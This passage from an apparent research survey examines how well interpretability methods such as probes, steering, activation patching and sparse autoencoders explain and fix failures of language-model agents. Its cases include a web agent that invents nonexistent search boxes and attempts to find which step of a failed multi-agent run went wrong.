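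Before using a probe to improve plans, researchers need to show that the model uses the information the probe reads. They could change the model's representation of "A is free" to "A is covered" and check whether it stops trying to pick up A, much as others swapped Texas for California. They could then have the model choose again whenever the probe flags a move, without telling it the answer, and count how many more plans reach the goal. They should compare the results with those from a validator and from a model that chooses again the same number of times, but at random steps.

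A probe would be most useful where nobody can write a validator, for example when a plan depends on how customers will react to a price rise. But in those cases the probe's training examples are also hard to label.

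## Do these methods work on agents that act over many steps?

A program can check a Blocksworld plan before any block is moved, because the rules fix what every action will do. But a language model agent buying a train ticket online has to see what the site shows after each click before deciding what to click next, just as a person would.

In the textbook definition of van Duijn and colleagues, such an agent is a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds each prompt, runs the tools and stores what has happened so far. In symbols, one step of the loop is

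$$h_t=u(h_{t-1},x_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t,x_t),\qquad E_{t+1}=f_{\text{env}}(E_t,a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest observation (such as the text of a web page), $h_t$ is the agent's memory, $a_t$ is the action it chooses, and $E_t$ is the state of the environment. The methods in the earlier sections examine $\pi$, the model's choice of an action. But the memory depends on everything the agent has done and seen, so the prompt usually grows during the run, and in the web example $f_{\text{env}}$ is a website that someone else runs.

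Errors can build up when an agent acts over many steps. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes surface-level failures, such as leaving a parenthesis out of a command, from trajectory-level failures, which develop over several steps. In one example, an agent has to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com, but it searches Google and clicks a result that takes it to Wikipedia. The run would still fail even if every later action were flawless. Patching activations at the step where the problem became visible would therefore miss the earlier step that caused it.

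They also point out that the same computations can succeed one day and fail the next because the site has changed or is down for maintenance. Studying the activations could not distinguish those two runs.

### A web agent that invents search boxes

The same group examined one failure in detail in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026). They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. Each prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps, a list of the available actions, and an instruction in capital letters not to use any others. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list.

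One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a site that sells used cars. The model tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list contained no such box. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been valid. When the researchers applied the logit lens to invalid actions, words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" ranked highest in the last few layers. The model seems to choose what people usually do on such sites without checking that this page allows it.

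A linear probe could often predict the error before the model had written anything. The probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 28, and reached an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out tasks. Probes did better at the start of the selector, the part of an action that identifies an element on the page. By that point the model has written a one-sentence thought and the type of action. Probes did well there even in the first layer, which suggests that some of the signal is in the text. For example, typing into a box may lead to more errors than clicking a link.

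The researchers then used the probe for steering. If $w$ is the probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each entry of the activation, the direction towards valid actions is

$$\hat v=-\frac{w/\sigma}{\|w/\sigma\|}$$

They added $\alpha\hat v$ to the activation for several values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=40$ in layer 17, at the start of the selector, this turned 85% of invalid actions into valid ones and 7% of valid actions into invalid ones.

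They also tried scaling chosen components, as in the parentheses repair. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invalid actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Here is what each method would do if its rates held over all 2,071 actions, of which about 675 were invalid and 1,396 valid:

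| Intervention | Invalid actions left | Valid actions broken | Total invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 675 | 0 | 675 (33%) |
| Scaling components | 615 | 34 | 649 (31%) |
| Steering, $\alpha=20$ | 165 | 43 | 208 (10%) |
| Steering, $\alpha=40$ | 101 | 98 | 199 (10%) |

Steering would remove about 476 invalid actions on net, while scaling components would remove only 26. But steering itself created almost half of the invalid actions that remain at $\alpha=40$. The gentler setting gives nearly the same net reduction and makes fewer than half as many valid actions invalid, so it looks like the better choice.

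Whether steering helps overall also depends on how often the model makes the mistake. At $\alpha=40$, steering does more harm than good when fewer than about 8% of actions are invalid. A stronger model might well be below that rate. Steering only when the probe raises an alarm could reduce the damage, but the study doesn't test this.

The reported percentages are consistent with a test on 41 invalid and 129 valid actions. With only 41 invalid actions, the true rate behind the 85% could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The researchers also appear to have picked the best strength and layer using those same cases, which would make the 85% somewhat too high.

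Steering's advantage over scaling components comes partly from timing. Scaling was applied a few tokens later, where the model writes the name of the element. Steering there fixed at most 46% of cases, which is still about five times the best result from scaling, though the two tests used different numbers of cases.

A more serious gap is the lack of a simple baseline. The researchers identified invalid actions by comparing them with the list, and a program could do the same while the agent runs, rejecting any invalid action and asking for another. Alternatively, the prompt could ask the agent for the number of an item on the list. Either method would probably remove most of these errors without reading activations.

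An action counts as "fixed" if it is on the list, so clicking "Careers" on the CarMax page would count even though it wouldn't help find a Tesla. The study doesn't report whether steering helped the agent finish more tasks.

### Why the explanation is only partial

Aghzal and colleagues mainly aimed to explain the error, and they say they only partly succeeded. They could detect the model's decision and change it, but they couldn't find out how the model made it. They attribute this to three assumptions that standard methods make but that don't hold for agents.

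**Localizability** is the assumption that a few components and a few places in the prompt account for the behaviour. To test it, the researchers amplified the MLP output of one layer at a time by a factor of ten, and added noise to one attention head at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were unlike the model's own errors. For example, amplifying layer 15 produced a code followed by a long string of zeros, whereas the model's own errors are plausible names for search boxes.

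That experiment is weak evidence, since multiplying a layer's output by ten would probably produce nonsense in any model. The poor results from scaling many components together are more persuasive. Even so, failing to find a small set of responsible components doesn't prove that none exists. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, by Yan, Wei and colleagues, describes a way to search for sets of components that matter jointly. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) traces the final result back through a whole written solution and reports small, concentrated sets of components behind particular reasoning behaviours. Neither result is about a web agent, but similar searches could be tried on one.

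The part of the prompt that caused the error was also hard to identify. When the model had written "Search", adding noise to the list of actions lowered the average probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. So the list makes the model more likely to name something that isn't on it, but nobody knows which property of the list causes this. The source of the name can also change from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover its name from the history when the list was corrupted.

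**Stationarity** is the assumption that researchers can compare two runs that differ in one controlled way, as the Dallas and Oakland questions do. But two web pages differ in hundreds of ways. The team tried to make matched pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen and rerunning that step. The model wrote an invalid action in only 38% of the reruns and chose another valid one in the rest.

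The two runs then diverged quickly. At the next step, they chose the same element only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words. Copying activations from one run to the other at that step would mix two different situations. The 38% could still provide usable pairs for the step where the deletion happened, and patching those would be a sensible next experiment.

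**Temporal locality** is the assumption that the decision is encoded at the point where the error appears. The probe at the end of the prompt predicts a bad action before the model has written anything, which is evidence against this assumption. Steering at that token fixed up to 41.5% of invalid actions (and broke 10.8% of valid ones), so the early signal has some effect on later actions. But the probe might partly be detecting awkward pages, such as those without a search box. A classifier trained only on the prompt text would show how much of the probe's 0.80 score comes from detecting such pages.

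Steering worked less well when a numbered list replaced the JSON list. At $\alpha=40$, it fixed 58.1% of invalid actions instead of 85.4% and still broke 7% of valid ones. At those rates, 381 of the 2,071 actions would be invalid, nearly twice as many as with the original format. The drop is too large to be mostly chance, although the steering direction clearly carries over to some extent. Training the probe on several formats might recover part of the loss. A company that redesigned its prompt would at least have to retest the steering.

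They also applied a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features. The ten features that best separated invalid from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They attribute this to SAEs trained on ordinary text lacking features for things like tracking a goal or committing to a strategy, and they want researchers to train SAEs on agents' runs. They may be right, but they looked only at the last layer, while steering worked best in layer 17. Examining layer 17 would be a sensible step before training new SAEs.

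The case study is also not a very clear example of a trajectory-level failure, because a program can catch the invalid action as soon as the model writes it. Nothing in the study resembles the agent that went to Wikipedia and then did everything right. Still, if the methods explain single-step errors poorly, there is little reason to expect them to do better on errors that develop over many steps.

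### Other agents and larger models

Aghzal and colleagues expect the same difficulties in other settings, such as tool use and coding. In the studies they cite, tool-using agents fail by choosing the wrong tool early, and they can't recover in later steps. Coding agents often misdiagnose a bug and then base their fix on that mistake. These findings describe the agents' behavior, and Aghzal and colleagues ran no experiments on such agents.

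Direct tests on other agents are scarce. The failed attempt to redirect GPT-OSS-20B in a grid is consistent with the case study, and that model is almost three times the size of the one in the case study. In *RoboIRS*, by contrast, steering a robot controller raised the share of tasks it completed, which is a better measure than the share of valid actions. This result shows that steering can help an agent even when nobody fully understands why it fails.

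When Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates incidents involving the company's models, it often asks which parts of the context drove a decision, much as in the web study with its list of actions. These investigations are the closest equivalent to that study on current frontier models. But investigating one serious incident can take far more staff time than a developer could give to each of 675 invalid clicks, and nobody seems to have repeated the web study on a large model or a coding agent.

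### Start with the transcript

An agent's failure can begin many steps before anyone notices it, so researchers first need to know where to look. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* that circuit analysis and similar methods explain single outputs and miss failures that arise from how an agent's parts interact over time. Aghzal and colleagues place their own study within a larger proposal, *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution* (2026). Under this proposal, explaining an agent takes several levels of attribution, which combine analysis of its behaviour with mechanistic work on the model.

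For the agent that ended up on Wikipedia, a researcher might first return to each step in turn, replace the agent's action with a better one and let the run continue. If the run succeeds only when the replacement comes at or before the click on the Wikipedia result, that click is the step to study. The researcher would then delete parts of the prompt at that step to see whether the agent had lost track of the words "espn.com". It would make sense to use a probe or a patch only after that, to find out whether the model still represented the instruction but failed to act on it. Finally, the researcher would strengthen that representation and see whether the agent goes to the right site.

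Several groups already study the behavioural links of this chain. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the earlier step, and the sentence within it, that drove an agent's action. Barke, Goyal and colleagues, in *AgentRx*, marked by hand the step where each of 115 failed runs went critically wrong, and built an automatic method to find such steps. *Explainability in Traditional and Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses logs from airline-service and web tasks to study how agents use tools, change strategy and recover from errors, and deliberately leaves out the model's internals.

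Aghzal and colleagues argue that mechanistic links are needed because behavioural tests show when agents fail but not what computation causes the failure, and can miss rare failures. If researchers knew the mechanism by which a model commits to a plan, they could monitor it and step in before the agent acts. This is a good argument when someone has found such a mechanism, but the web study found only a useful warning signal.

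Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog suggests judging each explanation of a model's behavior by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if misleading parameter names caused Gemma to make a coding error, renaming them should prevent it. In these tests, published in August 2026, tools that read activations did not improve predictions beyond what the transcript already allowed. That result is discouraging for mechanistic methods, though it could change with better tools or with models that write down less of their reasoning.

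### Can a model's activations locate the failed step?

Finding the step where a run went wrong takes people a long time, so developers would like a model to do it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested whether interpretability helps. They examined a second model, rather than the agents that failed, as it read the transcript of the failed run and tried to name the earliest step responsible.

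The transcripts come from Who&When, a benchmark of failures by teams of agents. Its automatically generated runs have 9 steps on average, and its hand-crafted ones have 29. Zheng and colleagues recorded the reading model's activation $x_k$ at the last token of each step $k$, and trained a linear probe on transcripts with known answers. For a new transcript, the prediction is the step with the highest score:

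$$\hat e=\arg\max_k\,(w\cdot\hat x_k+b)$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the activation after rescaling. Unlike the step-error classifiers for written reasoning, this probe has to pick one step from each run, so it can't raise alarms everywhere.

They also tried to get the model itself to output the number of the failed step, using a method they call grafting. First, they look for "locators", attention heads that tend to attend to the failed step. Then they use direct logit attribution to find "writers", the heads that contribute most to the step number the model outputs. On a new transcript, they choose a step by a vote among the locators and add a signal for that step's number to the writers' output.

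These are some of the results, as the percentage of runs in which each method named the right step. For the small models, the prompting columns give the best of three strategies:

| Model | Short runs: prompting | Short runs: probe | Short runs: grafting | Long runs: prompting | Long runs: probe | Long runs: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
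| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | – | – | 35.7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | – | – | 39.3 | – | – |

Probing identifies the failed step much better than prompting does, by 33 points for Qwen 7B on short runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models represent which step failed but don't output it. But the probe was trained on labelled failures, and the prompted model was given none. If failures in this benchmark tend to come early, or from one type of agent, a probe could learn that pattern without detecting what went wrong.

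The results for the smallest model add to this concern. Its probe found the failed step in 36.5% of short runs, even though a model with half a billion parameters probably can't follow a team of agents well enough to diagnose their failures. Two simple baselines would help here, always guessing the most common position and training a classifier on the text alone, but the study includes neither.

The test sets are also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes the long-run result by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers trained a separate probe at two places in every layer and don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the probe with the best test result, its score is probably partly luck, because it was the best of several dozen.

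Grafting identified the right step more often than any of the three prompting strategies for all seven small models, on both short and long runs. It needs labels to find the locators, but none for a new transcript after that. More importantly, the locators' votes are available before the graft, so a developer could count them and leave the model's output alone. The edit supplies the answer directly, as it did when researchers added a capital's output vector to Gemma.

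To find the step that made a long run fail, a developer would still do best to ask a strong model. Claude Opus 4.8, given no labelled examples, found the right step in 39.3% of the long runs, against 28.6% for the best probe. Probes on a larger open model might close that gap, since the largest one in the study has only 7 billion parameters. Recording the agent's own activations while it acts might work better still. Researchers could also use the web study's probe to score every step of a failed run, then check whether the step it flags most strongly is the one people blame.
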